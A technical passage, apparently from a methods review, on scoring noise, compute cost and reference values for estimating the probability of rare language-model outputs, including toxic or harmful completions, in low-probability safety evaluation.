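These losses are on a different scale from Wu and Hilton's. Apart from a small correction that keeps the loss finite at zero, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of m in either direction has a loss of 2√m + 2/√m − 4. A loss of 18 therefore corresponds to an error of about 120-fold, and a loss of 139 to about 5,000-fold. Even a perfect estimator would have a loss of about 1/(2λ), where λ is the expected number of hits. At five expected hits this is 0.1, less than 1% of either method's loss in the lowest band.

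After filtering, GA-AMLS no longer beats QLD on every model. With the bands weighted by their number of targets, the average loss on the two-layer model is 53 for QLD and 40 for GA-AMLS over all targets, 38 and 45 over targets with at least 20 hits, and 31 and 51 over those with at least 50. GA-AMLS stays ahead on the other two models, although its lead on the four-layer model shrinks from 21 against QLD's 47 to 23 against 27. The unfiltered result for the two-layer model also depends on the averaging method. In the main comparison, which weights the eight distributions equally, QLD and GA-AMLS are nearly tied at 54 and 51, because GA-AMLS had a loss of 273 on hex, which has only 159 targets.

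The reversal on the two-layer model has little to do with noise. QLD overestimates the rarest tokens most, so removing them removes its worst results and makes the average depend more on common tokens. QLD beats GA-AMLS on the most common tokens for the two-layer and four-layer models, where the relative error of the reference is at most 2.2%. GA-AMLS's high loss in that band could come from a few targets. Under the paper's penalty for zero, returning zero for a target at 10⁻⁵ gives a loss of about 3,400, compared with about 30 for a target at 10⁻⁹. About a dozen such failures among the 516 two-layer targets in the band would be enough to explain GA-AMLS's average.

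The more reliable evidence for GA-AMLS comes from the targets with 50 to 199 hits. These have probabilities between about 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁸, and their reference values have errors of at most 14%. On these targets, GA-AMLS beats QLD on all three models by a factor of about 2.4 to 4.5.

### When rarer targets get more weight

Parulekar and Liu also gave rare targets extra weight by dividing each target's loss by its reference probability raised to a power γ, which they call the rarity premium. With γ set to 1 or 2, GA-AMLS still beat QLD after both filters. They conclude that its lead on rare tokens does not come only from the noisiest reference values, and the band results support this.

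Weighting by a noisy reference, however, gives low counts more weight than high ones. If two tokens with the same true probability happen to get five and ten hits, their weights differ by a factor of two when γ is 1 and by a factor of four when γ is 2. With this weighting, noise can change the expected ranking of the estimators. For a token with 20 expected hits, the estimate with the lowest expected loss is about 8% below the true probability when γ is 1 and about 14% below when γ is 2. This slightly favours GA-AMLS, because QLD overestimates, but the effect is far too small to explain losses that differ by a factor of several.

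The relative penalty for underestimates and overestimates matters much more. When the loss penalises underestimates heavily, as the Itakura–Saito loss does, QLD does much better than GA-AMLS, with an average loss of 7.9 against 670 on the one-layer model. This is because such a loss penalises QLD's overestimates only lightly, and GA-AMLS occasionally makes severe underestimates.

### How the noise compares with the estimators' own errors

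Parulekar and Liu compare, on a base-10 logarithmic scale, the error of a five-hit reference value (0.19) with the standard deviation of each estimator's error across tokens. This standard deviation is 0.7 to 3.1 for GA-AMLS and 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD, depending on the testbed. Even when it is 0.6, a five-hit reference contributes only about 10% as much variance as the estimator.

Each method was run five times on each of 264 targets, and variation between runs made up at most 1.2% of the total variance. This rules out the estimators' own sampling noise as the main cause of the variation between tokens. It doesn't rule out errors in the reference, because all five runs were compared with the same reference value, and an error in that value would look like a consistent error in the estimator. The evidence that reference noise is small is the comparison of 0.19 with 0.6 or more.

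### What to do about the noise in scoring

Most remedies depend on the hit counts, which is another reason to publish them. Filtering by count is simple, but it removes the rare targets the test is meant for. A minimum of 50 hits limits the test to probabilities above 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, which excludes more than a quarter of the range on a logarithmic scale. Tokens near the new cut-off still qualify partly by luck, although this matters much less at 50 hits than at five. Reporting scores separately for each band of hit counts is better, because it keeps the rare targets and shows which results depend on them.

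Another option is to give less weight to targets with unreliable reference values. The weights should account for both the variance of the reference, which is inversely proportional to the target's number of hits, and the estimator's own variation between tokens. With a standard deviation of 0.6 for the estimator and 0.19 for the reference, a five-hit target should get about 90% as much weight as a common one, so weighting correctly changes almost nothing at present. Weighting by the number of hits alone would give a target at 10⁻⁵ about 8,600 times as much weight as one with five hits, and the score would hardly depend on rare tokens.

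Subtracting the expected noise doesn't affect the ranking, since the same amount comes off every method's score, but it shows how close an estimator is to perfect. With the Itakura–Saito loss, this can be done nearly exactly. The loss contains ln K, which is too low on average. Replacing it with

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K − 0.577

gives a value whose average over runs is within about 0.001 of ln λ at five expected hits. For a target with five hits, this changes 1.609 to 1.706 and lowers the loss by 0.097. A perfect estimator would then score almost exactly zero on average, although its corrected loss on some individual targets would be negative.

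The corrected formula also works for a target with no hits, where the sum is empty and the expression equals −0.577, so it solves the problem of zero counts in a fresh sample. The correction assumes that the reference is right on average for each target, so it should be used with a fresh sample. It can't remove the selection bias in a run that also chose the targets.

Tuning an estimator on tokens with accurate reference values also reduces the effect of reference errors. Parulekar and Liu tuned GA-AMLS on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, whose reference values are accurate to within about 0.5%. The tuning therefore couldn't fit noise in the reference, but settings that work well at 10⁻⁴ may not be the best at 10⁻⁹.

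A reference run with four times as many inputs would lower the average noise floor from 0.016 to 0.004 for the same targets. Hoga and Dimitriadis show that a more precise reference also makes statistical tests better at telling two methods apart. But if the researchers used the extra inputs to extend the test to rarer tokens, the new targets near the lower limit would have only about five hits, and the noise floor would stay about the same.

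The best published loss is 0.55, so a larger run would hardly change the scores of published estimators. It would start to matter for estimators with losses of around 0.1, where reference noise would make up roughly a sixth of the score.

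## What the computation costs and where it stops being feasible

Whether a larger reference run is worth doing depends on its price, which starts from a simple formula:

machine time = forward passes × operations per pass ÷ operations per second

An operation is one multiplication or addition of two floating-point numbers. The sample-size formula gives the number of passes for a given rarity and error, and the model's dimensions give the operations per pass. The computation's speed is harder to estimate without a trial run.

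### Operations in one forward pass

Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer is multiplying vectors by matrices of weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Each weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so a pass takes about two operations per weight at every position.

In the standard models, each layer has four 512 × 512 matrices for attention, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which widens the vector at each position and then narrows it again. The wider size is four times the model's width by default, or 2,048 here, according to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/config/HookedTransformerConfig.py*. That makes 12 × 512², or about 3.1 million, weights per layer. Documentation on Mintlify for another GPT-style model uses the same formula. At two operations per weight, a layer takes 6.3 million operations per position.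 The final matrix has 512 × 48,262 weights and takes 49 million operations at each position where the program computes logits.

The size of a published model confirms these counts. In the four-layer model, the layers, the final matrix and the table that turns tokens into vectors have 62.0 million weights in total, or 248 MB at four bytes each. The weight file on Hugging Face (Nanda, *GELU_4L512W_C4_Code*) is 254 MB. Position vectors, biases and some stored true/false values plausibly account for the other 6 MB.

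The next table gives the operations for a 33-token input, the length of a hex input. It leaves out the comparisons between pairs of positions in attention, which add about 1% per layer.

| Model | Layers | Logits at the last position | Total | Share for logits | Total with logits at every position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 208 million | 49 million | 257 million | 19% | 1.84 billion |
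| Two layers | 415 million | 49 million | 465 million | 11% | 2.05 billion |
| Four layers | 830 million | 49 million | 880 million | 6% | 2.46 billion |

According to its documentation, the TransformerLens library by default returns one logit for every input, position and vocabulary token, so a careless program does the amount of arithmetic in the last column. For the one-layer model, that is about seven times what is necessary. For a batch of 65,536 inputs, the full array holds about 104 billion numbers and takes 417 GB of memory in 32-bit format, while the logits at the last position take only 12.7 GB. The library can also run without calculating logits, so the program itself can take the final vector at the last position, apply the model's last normalization step and multiply by the final matrix.

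A program can save more computation in the last layer, where only the last position's output matters. Earlier positions must still supply the vectors that attention reads, but they can skip the feed-forward network and half of the attention matrices. This cuts the total from 257 million to 89 million operations for the one-layer model and from 880 million to 712 million for the four-layer model. It requires custom code, so it makes sense only if you plan many runs.

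### A published count to check against

Parulekar and Liu report that ITGIS takes 2.30 × 10¹³ operations per target for forward passes alone, in a row labelled as the two-layer model. With a budget of 65,536 passes, that is about 3.5 × 10⁸ operations per pass.

The calculation above gives 3.51 × 10⁸ for a two-layer model with 24 input tokens and logits at the last position only, and 24 is within the testbeds' range of 21 to 34. A one-layer model would need 48-token inputs for the same figure, and a four-layer model 12-token inputs. A four-layer model with 26 tokens would fit almost as well if the count covered only multiplications, but counting only multiplications contradicts the row's label.

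The 24-token, two-layer case is therefore a reasonable standard example. A reference run of 2³² passes requires 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. This would take 4.2 hours on one accelerator (a chip built for this kind of arithmetic) that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second.

Running all 24 testbeds at this speed would take about 100 hours if every input had 21 tokens, and about 160 hours if every input had 34. These are calculated estimates, and Wu and Hilton's actual runs may have taken much longer.

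### How fast real programs run

The assumed speed of 10¹⁴ operations per second is optimistic for many programs. Manufacturers usually advertise an accelerator's speed in 16-bit or shorter formats, but 32-bit arithmetic, which is safer when logits are nearly tied, is often much slower. A program also loses time when it generates inputs on an ordinary processor, moves data between chips or uses batches too small to keep the accelerator busy.

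Parulekar and Liu's measurements give some idea of the gap. GA-AMLS took 408 seconds and roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per target, or about 7 × 10¹² operations per second. ITGIS took 72 seconds, including backward passes, which work out how each input token affects the target's logit. Its operation count includes only forward passes. MHIS has the same budget, and its count, which includes backward passes, is three times as high. If including backward passes would also triple the ITGIS count, ITGIS ran at about 10¹² operations per second.

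| Sustained speed (operations per second) | Where the figure comes from | Inputs per second | Time for 2³² inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Assumption | 285,000 | 4.2 hours |
| 1.7 × 10¹³ | Speed needed to finish in a day | 50,000 | 1 day |
| 7 × 10¹² | GA-AMLS measurement | 20,000 | 2.5 days |
| 10¹² | ITGIS measurement, with backward passes | 2,700 | 18 days |

A reference run would probably be faster than the measured speeds. GA-AMLS moves only 2,000 simulated vectors at a time and has to finish each step before starting the next, while a reference run can use any batch size that fits in memory. But a poorly written sampling program could easily be as slow as these methods, and the difference between a four-hour run and an 18-day run is large enough to justify testing the program's speed.

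A pilot run of 2²² inputs, 1/1,024 of the full run, takes 84 seconds at 50,000 inputs per second. Multiplying that time by 1,024 gives an estimate for the full run. Someone can repeat the pilot with several batch sizes and use the fastest, as long as the full run keeps the same number format and checks.

### What a run costs in money

At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per accelerator, the standard example costs about $13, and all 24 testbeds cost $300 to $500 at 10¹⁴ operations per second. At the speed measured for GA-AMLS, the testbeds would cost about 14 times as much, or $4,000 to $7,000. These costs are proportional to the hourly price, so they can be rescaled to a current quote.

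The estimators do not always save much computation. Evaluating GA-AMLS on the 256 targets of one testbed takes about 256 × 3 × 10¹⁵, or 7.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is half as many as the reference run for the two-layer model, and the reference run covers the whole vocabulary. For one target, GA-AMLS takes about 1/500 as many operations as the reference run, so it makes sense for a single worrying output or a model too large for brute force. QLD takes 3.34 × 10¹² operations per target, so 256 targets take less than 1/1,700 of the operations in the reference run, not counting the 65,536 forward passes that all the targets share.

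At this price, the precision of the published reference values seems to be a choice that other researchers could revisit. Lowering the error at 10⁻⁹ to 10% on all 24 testbeds would take 100 to 150 accelerator-days and cost roughly $7,000 to $11,000 under the same assumptions. A research group could afford that, but the added precision would hardly change the ranking of current estimators.

### How the limit moves with rarity and model size

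The next table extends the calculation to rarer outputs and to a model with 7 billion weights, which is small by commercial standards. With 24-token inputs, that model takes about 2 × 7 billion × 24, or 3.4 × 10¹¹, operations per pass, nearly 1,000 times as many as the two-layer model. Times are for one accelerator running at 10¹⁴ operations per second, and prices assume it costs $3 an hour.

| Goal | Forward passes | Two-layer model | 7-billion-weight model |
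|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run (48% error at 10⁻⁹) | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 4.2 hours ($13) | 167 days ($12,000) |
| 10% error at 10⁻⁹ | 10¹¹ | 4.1 days ($290) | 10.6 years ($280,000) |
| 10% error at 10⁻¹⁰ | 10¹² | 41 days ($2,900) | 106 years ($2.8 million) |
| 10% error at 10⁻¹² | 10¹⁴ | 11 years ($290,000) | 10,600 years ($280 million) |

Accelerator-years measure expense more than waiting time. Random inputs are independent, so the work can be split almost perfectly across machines. A run that takes 11 years on one accelerator would take four days on 1,000, and would still cost $290,000. Whether that is too much for one set of reference values depends on the budget, so sampling doesn't become infeasible at any sharp point.

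The table also shows that replacing the two-layer model with the 7-billion-weight model raises the cost about as much as going from a probability of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² on the small one. A researcher with a modest budget can therefore get reference values for the larger model by choosing less rare outputs. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁷ with a 10% error would take 39 days and cost about $2,800. Such values would test an estimator on a more realistic model, but would not show how it behaves at 10⁻⁹.

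### Longer outputs and events that need a judge

All these figures are for a single output token. Generating longer text, such as the harmful completions that Angell and colleagues study, takes more computation.

A program can reuse the stored vectors for earlier tokens, so each new token requires work at only one position. For the two-layer model, this work takes 62 million operations, including 49 million for the logits. Generating 100 tokens after a 24-token input therefore takes about 6.5 billion operations, 18 times as many as generating one token. For the 7-billion-weight model, the increase is only about fivefold, because the logits are a small part of its work, but this still lengthens the standard run from 167 days to 2.3 years. Generation is also likely to run further below the accelerator's top speed, since the program must finish each token before it starts the next.

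Deciding whether the event happened can take more computation than generating the text. Checking for a target token takes almost none, but an event such as "the answer contains dangerous instructions" may require another model to read the output, a case Wu and Hilton also consider. If that model has 7 billion weights and reads the 24-token input, the 100-token output and 100 tokens of instructions, each check takes about 3.1 × 10¹² operations, nearly 500 times as many as the two-layer model needed to write the text. Checking 2³² outputs this way would take a little over four accelerator-years.

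If a small classifier filters the outputs first and passes only one in 1,000 to the judge, the judging time falls to about a day and a half. But the resulting probability is too low if the classifier discards some real cases, and these missed cases are hard to detect. Suppose the event has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the classifier misses half of the cases. A million randomly chosen rejects would contain an expected 0.005 missed cases, so judging those rejects would almost certainly find none.

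The judge's mistakes set another limit, which more computation doesn't remove. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in a million, a run of 2³² inputs produces about 4,300 false alarms, while an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ produces only about four real cases. Someone would have to review all the flagged outputs to find the real cases, which is feasible for 4,300 outputs but not for the 4.3 million that a judge with an error rate of one in 1,000 would flag. This review also can't recover any real cases the judge missed.

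### Why faster hardware helps sampling more than enumeration

Sampling can reach outputs ten times rarer for the same money once hardware does ten times as much arithmetic per dollar. If arithmetic per dollar doubled every two years, that improvement would take between six and seven years.

Enumeration benefits far less from the same progress. Each additional free token multiplies the number of inputs by 48,262, which is between 15 and 16 doublings. At that rate, it would take about 31 years for one more free token to become feasible.

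The current limit is between two and four free tokens. If the free tokens come at the end of the input, the program can reuse the stored vectors and compute only the last position for each input, which takes 62 million operations for the two-layer model.

| Free tokens at the end | Possible inputs | Time on one accelerator | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48,262 | Under a second | Negligible |
| 2 | 2.3 × 10⁹ | 24 minutes | About $1 |
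| 3 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2.2 years | $58,000 |
| 4 | 5.4 × 10¹⁸ | 107,000 years | $2.8 billion |

Enumerating three free tokens takes a lot of compute but is feasible for a large organisation, and it would give an exact result for every token in the vocabulary. It would also take less compute than estimating a probability of 10⁻¹² to within 10% by sampling, which takes 11 accelerator-years. Enumerating four free tokens is infeasible for anyone.

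For sampling, by contrast, doubling the length of the input only roughly doubles the operations in each pass.

### Choosing between enumeration, sampling and neither

The choice between enumeration and sampling depends on the number of possible inputs N, the number of random inputs that sampling needs, and the number of forward passes the budget allows. If N is within the budget, enumeration is usually better, even when sampling needs somewhat fewer passes, because enumeration gives an exact result. If N exceeds the budget but the number of random inputs does not, sampling is the only option. If both exceed it, the researcher has to accept a larger error, study a more common output, narrow the input distribution, or use a different kind of reference value.

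The table applies this rule to the two-layer model with a budget of 10¹¹ passes, which is about four days on one accelerator at the assumed speed. "Any" means the choice doesn't depend on that column.

| Possible inputs | Probability to measure | Relative error wanted | Passes for sampling | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48,262 (one free token) | Any | Any | Any | Enumeration |
| 2.3 × 10⁹ (two free tokens) | Any | Any | Any | Enumeration |
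| 1.1 × 10¹⁴ (three free tokens) | 10⁻⁹ | 10% | 10¹¹ | Sampling |
| 1.1 × 10¹⁴ (three free tokens) | 10⁻¹² | 10% | 10¹⁴ | Neither, but enumeration on a budget of a few accelerator-years |
| 5.4 × 10¹⁸ or more | 10⁻⁹ | 50% | 4 × 10⁹ | Sampling |
| 5.4 × 10¹⁸ or more | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 10¹³ | Neither |
| 5.4 × 10¹⁸ or more | 10⁻¹² | 50% | 4 × 10¹² | Neither |
| 5.4 × 10¹⁸ or more | Zero or merely very small | Not applicable | No number is enough | Neither |

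All the standard testbeds have at least 5.4 × 10¹⁸ possible inputs, except perhaps icl if its word lists are short. The numbers of passes in the table are the same for any model, but the number that can be run in a given time is not. The same four accelerator-days allow only about 100 million passes on the 7-billion-weight model. That is too few to enumerate two free tokens from scratch, and sampling could reach a 10% error only for probabilities of 10⁻⁶ or more.

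## Reference values for models and events too large for brute force

Researchers who study models with billions of weights, or events in long generated texts, need reference values for testing their estimators that don't come from counting hits. They count hits for less rare events and extrapolate, trust a long run of an unbiased estimator, check whether different methods agree, or construct cases where they know the probability in advance. For some events they can also get precise values without counting hits, but only when the randomness is in the model's output.

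### Randomness in the inputs and in the outputs

In the standard testbeds, only the inputs are random. Most of the 2026 work instead fixes one prompt and estimates how often the model's random choice of tokens produces a rare text. Examples are *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) and *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026).

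A reference value for random inputs needs a formal input distribution and one forward pass per draw, and each draw gives only a hit or a miss. A reference value for random outputs needs a fixed prompt, a temperature, a maximum length and a rule for which finished texts count as hits. Each generated token takes a forward pass, but that pass also gives the exact probability of every possible next token.

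The same information would make the standard testbeds much easier if they used temperature 1. The probability of a token would then be the average, over random inputs, of the probability the model gives it, so every input would contribute to the estimate for every token. But this average is a different quantity from the probability at temperature 0. For example, a token that the model gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ on every input has a probability of 10⁻⁶ at temperature 1 and zero at temperature 0.

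A reference value for one fixed prompt also applies only to that prompt. If an output has a probability of 10⁻⁹ on each of 999 prompts and 10⁻⁴ on one other, its average probability over the thousand is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the reference value for any of the 999. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the risk in deployment may be an average over many inputs, but they fix the input to isolate the problem of finding rare outputs.

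### Precise values from next-token probabilities

Yang and colleagues' main test asks whether a particular token appears anywhere in a text of 10, 30 or 50 generated tokens. They calculate the reference without waiting for the token to appear:

1. Let the model generate a text from the prompt.
2. At each position, note the probability that the model gave the target token, and stop after the position where the target first appears, if it does.
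3. Add up the noted probabilities.
4. Average these sums over many texts.

If the model gave the target probabilities of 2 × 10⁻⁹, 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁹ at the three positions of a short text, that text contributes their sum, 3.5 × 10⁻⁹. The average is correct because a text that contains the target has exactly one first occurrence. Given the tokens so far, the chance that this occurrence comes next is the probability the model gives the target. Counting that probability at each position, instead of whether the target appeared there, therefore leaves the average unchanged and removes most of the noise. Re and colleagues apply the same kind of averaging to general quantities.

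The table lists reference values from the three studies, one event per row. Errors marked "calculated" come from applying the counting error formula to the number of hits.

| Event | Model | Reference method | Texts | Reference probability | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token appears within 50 tokens (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-2 Small | Next-token probabilities | 1,024,000 | 3.97 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.74% |
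| One token appears within 10 tokens (Yang and colleagues) | Gemma-2 | Next-token probabilities | 1,024,000 | 1.08 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.32% |
| Three tokens appear in a given order (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-2 Small | Next-token probabilities | 512,000 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.2% |
| Three tokens appear in any order (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-2 Small | Next-token probabilities | 512,000 | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.2% |
| Profanity score above 0.999, 10 tokens (Yang and colleagues) | Gemma-2 | Counting | 512,000 | 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 18% |
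| Toxic story (Liu and colleagues) | TinyStories-33M | Counting | 1,048,576 | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% (calculated) |
| Harmful answer about illegal goods (Liu and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Counting | 10,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 20% (calculated) |
| Extreme readability score (Dorman and colleagues) | TinyStories-8M | Counting | 4.2 million | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for a single hit | 100% (calculated) |

Gemma-2 has about 2.6 billion weights, some 40 times as many as the largest model in the standard testbeds. At the generation speed Yang and colleagues measured, its million texts would have taken roughly 14 hours on one accelerator. Counting hits to the same precision would take about 5 × 10¹² texts, or more than 8,000 years on the same chip. The reference values took 3% of the forward passes in the single-token tests.

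The advantage shrinks when an event has several parts. For three tokens in order, a text contributes only if the first two have already appeared, so most texts contribute zero and the error rises to 7%. Counting would still be far worse, since 512,000 texts would contain 0.64 hits on average. The profanity score has no such shortcut, and Yang and colleagues counted. The claim that they tested events as rare as 10⁻⁹ therefore applies only to single tokens. Their references stop at about 10⁻⁶ for three tokens in order and about 10⁻⁵ for the profanity score.

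The small stated errors are also reliable only if the sample includes any rare texts that contribute much of the token's probability. Suppose a token has a probability of 10⁻⁹ in ordinary texts, but one text in ten million turns into computer code in which the token has a 50% chance of appearing. Its true probability is then about 5 × 10⁻⁸. A run of 1,024,000 texts has a 90% chance of containing no such text. Without one, the run would give a reference of 10⁻⁹, about one-fiftieth of the true value, with a stated error of perhaps 1%, because the error is calculated from the scatter among the texts drawn.

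Nobody has shown that this happened, but some of the tested tokens, such as "soDeliveryDate" and "ThumbnailImage", look like fragments of code that could be much more likely in a few unusual contexts. One useful check is to measure how much of the total comes from the largest few contributions. If a single text supplies a third of it, the sample has probably missed other such contexts. If the sample contains no such text, the check won't reveal the problem. Without assumptions about the model, a million texts can't rule out missed contexts with a combined probability of up to about 3 × 10⁻⁶, the same limit as for counting.

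### Counting at a milder rarity

Where next-token probabilities don't help, researchers usually count how often an event occurs, which works only if it is common enough. According to Yang and colleagues, the smallest non-zero reference value that Angell and colleagues used was 10⁻⁴. Liu and colleagues took 1,048,576 texts from a small model trained on children's stories and counted those that an automatic classifier scored above a toxicity threshold.

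For one prompt, their reference of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ corresponds to 13 hits, and the exact 95% interval runs from 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues compared their own method and two others with this value, and reported relative errors from 1% for their best version to 35% for the method of Angell and colleagues. All these estimates lie inside the interval, so the reference can't show which is closest to the truth, and a relative error of 1% against it has little meaning. The scatter between repeated runs is better evidence for the new method because it doesn't depend on the reference. The standard deviation was about 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the best versions of the new method and about 4 × 10⁻⁵ for the other two.

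Even an accurate count for a less rare event doesn't show how a method behaves on rarer ones. Yang and colleagues tested Dorman and colleagues' method on five tokens with known reference values. The method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes a long series of small random changes to a text and steers them towards the event. The table also shows estimates from Yang and colleagues' own importance-sampling method.

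| Token | Reference | Markov chain method | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.19 × 10⁻⁴ |
| atten | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.40 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.48 × 10⁻⁶ |
| iminary | 1.78 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 2.42 × 10⁻⁶ |
| sembly | 1.18 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 9.35 × 10⁻⁸ |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.44 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 1.29 × 10⁻⁸ |

The Markov chain estimate is within 3% of the reference at 6 × 10⁻⁴, 35% too low at 10⁻⁵, and zero at smaller probabilities. A researcher who checked it only on the first token would have missed the larger errors.

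This is a reason for caution about extending a check, but it is weaker evidence about the method itself. Yang and colleagues ran each chain for 1,219 steps at each steering strength, while Dorman and colleagues used 40,000, about 33 times as many. Yang and colleagues also kept the same settings for every token, whereas Dorman and colleagues advise adjusting them case by case. The computing budget was slightly larger than for one importance-sampling estimate, so the comparison is fair in terms of computation, but it doesn't show that longer chains would also have found nothing.

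### Extrapolating from the counts

Another option is to make the event stricter step by step, count hits as far as possible, and extrapolate the trend, though the estimate quickly becomes uncertain. For a different prompt, Liu and colleagues' probabilities correspond to 303, 128 and 46 hits at toxicity score thresholds of 3, 4 and 5. Extrapolating from the counts at 3 and 4, on the assumption that each further point lowers the probability by the same factor, would have predicted 54 hits at 5, which is consistent with the 46 observed.

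Extrapolating to a threshold of 16 is less reliable. The rate of decline between thresholds 3 and 4 gives a probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁹, while the rate between 4 and 5 gives 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, about a sixth as much. Both estimates assume that the rate stays constant for eleven more points, and the true probability could be zero if the classifier never scores a text that high.

Dorman and colleagues found a case in which the trend changes at the extreme. They measured how hard a small model's stories are to read, using an index that rises with word and sentence length. For most stories, a higher index went with a slightly lower probability under the model. But some texts had both very high indexes and high probabilities, and many of these repeat a syllable dozens of times to form one enormous word. Once the model starts to repeat itself, more repetition becomes likely. Counts of ordinary stories would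 not have predicted these texts, because a different mechanism produces them.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates over the number of queries instead. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, the method estimates the probability of a bad behaviour separately for many prompts, then uses the riskiest of them to predict how risky the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. A forecast from 1,000 prompts for the worst of 100,000, for example, can be checked against 100,000 actual prompts. This check supports forecasts up to that size, but it provides little evidence about a billion prompts if a new kind of prompt appears only among the last few hundred million.

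Dorman and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary, with precise estimates for a few prompts used to make a forecast for many. An error in those estimates would then carry over into the forecast.

### A long run of an unbiased method

Importance sampling can replace counting if its estimates are correct on average. Re and colleagues state that this requires the altered distribution to give some probability to every text that contributes to the answer. A language model usually meets this condition because it gives every text a probability above zero, but that probability can be so low that the run never produces the text.

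Suppose an event can happen in two ways. Way A has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and way B has 9 × 10⁻⁹, so the event has a probability of 10⁻⁸. The altered distribution produces A in half of its samples and B in one sample in a hundred million. A run of 64,000 samples then has about 32,000 hits, almost certainly all from A. The estimate is about 10⁻⁹, a tenth of the true value, even though its calculated error is only about 0.4%.

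The estimate is still right on average. About one run in 1,600 includes a text from B, and that text's large weight makes the run's estimate roughly 1,400 times the true probability. A few runs will agree with each other because none of them includes a text from B.

Researchers often check importance sampling by measuring how uneven the hits' weights are, since a few huge weights suggest that the estimate may be unreliable. Here every hit from A can have the same weight, so the check gives a perfect result. Yang and colleagues likewise use the observed weights as rough feedback in their own method, and state that these cannot certify coverage of paths to the event that the samples haven't visited.

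A long importance sampling run gives a lower limit on the true probability. Because the estimate is never negative and is right on average, it can exceed 20 times the true probability in at most 5% of runs. One twentieth of the estimate is therefore a lower limit with at least 95% confidence, whatever the altered distribution missed. This requires a fresh sample, drawn after the researcher has settled on the distribution. Importance sampling gives no matching upper limit, so that has to come from direct sampling. If importance sampling gives 10⁻⁸ and a million direct samples contain no hits, the true probability is probably between 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 3 × 10⁻⁶. Lowering the upper limit takes more direct sampling, which is the computation the researcher wanted to avoid.

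Researchers have also demonstrated only modest precision. Yang and colleagues tested 60 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, using 128 samples per estimate. For each token, they measured the error factor that 95% of estimates stayed within, and these factors averaged 15. Their main comparisons stop at a tolerance of about a factor of three, since checking tighter ones could take more direct sampling than was feasible. This precision is useful for finding the order of magnitude of a risk, but a reference value should be much more accurate than the estimators it is used to evaluate.

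Liu and colleagues' weighted ensemble method samples from the original model rather than an altered distribution. It generates many texts at once and pauses at intervals to sort the partial texts into groups. It copies texts in sparsely filled groups, drops some from crowded ones, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps its total weight. They prove that the estimate is right on average however the texts are grouped, even at random. But when they grouped texts at random as a control, 91% of runs returned zero for an event with a probability of about 10⁻⁵.

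Dorman and colleagues could compare their estimates with direct samples only where the direct samples had hits. Where there were none, they relied on internal checks. They repeated the analysis on random selections of their chains to get intervals, discarded groups of chains that disagreed with one another, and looked at how the estimates changed when they doubled the length of the chains. Some estimates in the tails changed by almost their own size. They conclude that the tail values may change substantially with more steps but probably have the right order of magnitude.

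They also report that strongly steered chains often became stuck in highly repetitive texts, which makes that conclusion less certain. If all the chains miss the same kind of text, their results will agree, and doubling the chains' length may not change them. Dorman and colleagues compared the precision of the two methods in places without direct hits. In one version of the comparison, they treated their own estimates, which they describe as their best guess, as the true probabilities. That version can't serve as an independent check.

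Re and colleagues reduced the variance of Dorman and colleagues' estimator, but the reduction has the same limit. Repeated estimates scatter less, which doesn't show whether the original chains missed part of the event.

### Agreement between methods

Two methods that agree are more convincing than one, provided they would not make the same mistake. Liu and colleagues give a clear example of two methods that did make the same mistake. They set up two existing methods, one of them from Angell and colleagues, to estimate how often a story's toxicity score exceeds 5. They then reused the same samples to estimate how often the score exceeds lower thresholds, which more stories exceed.

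| Threshold | Reference | Hits in the reference | Twisted SMC | Method of Angell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 46 | 4.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.53 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4.5 | 6.58 × 10⁻⁵ | 69 | 5.53 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.25 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 1.22 × 10⁻⁴ | 128 | 7.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.79 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 2.89 × 10⁻⁴ | 303 | 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ |

At a threshold of 3, the two methods' estimates differ by 7%, and both are about 60% too low. Each method had concentrated its samples on stories that score above 5, so both largely missed those that score between 3 and 5. The count has an error of about 6% here, which is precise enough to show that both estimates are too low. Without it, their agreement would have looked like evidence that they were correct. Liu and colleagues' own method stayed within 15% of the reference at every threshold because it always generates text from the original model.

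The test puts the other two methods at a disadvantage, since a user who cared about the threshold of 3 would normally set them up again for it. But it fairly represents what happens when the definition of a harmful output changes after sampling, which is the situation Liu and colleagues had in mind.

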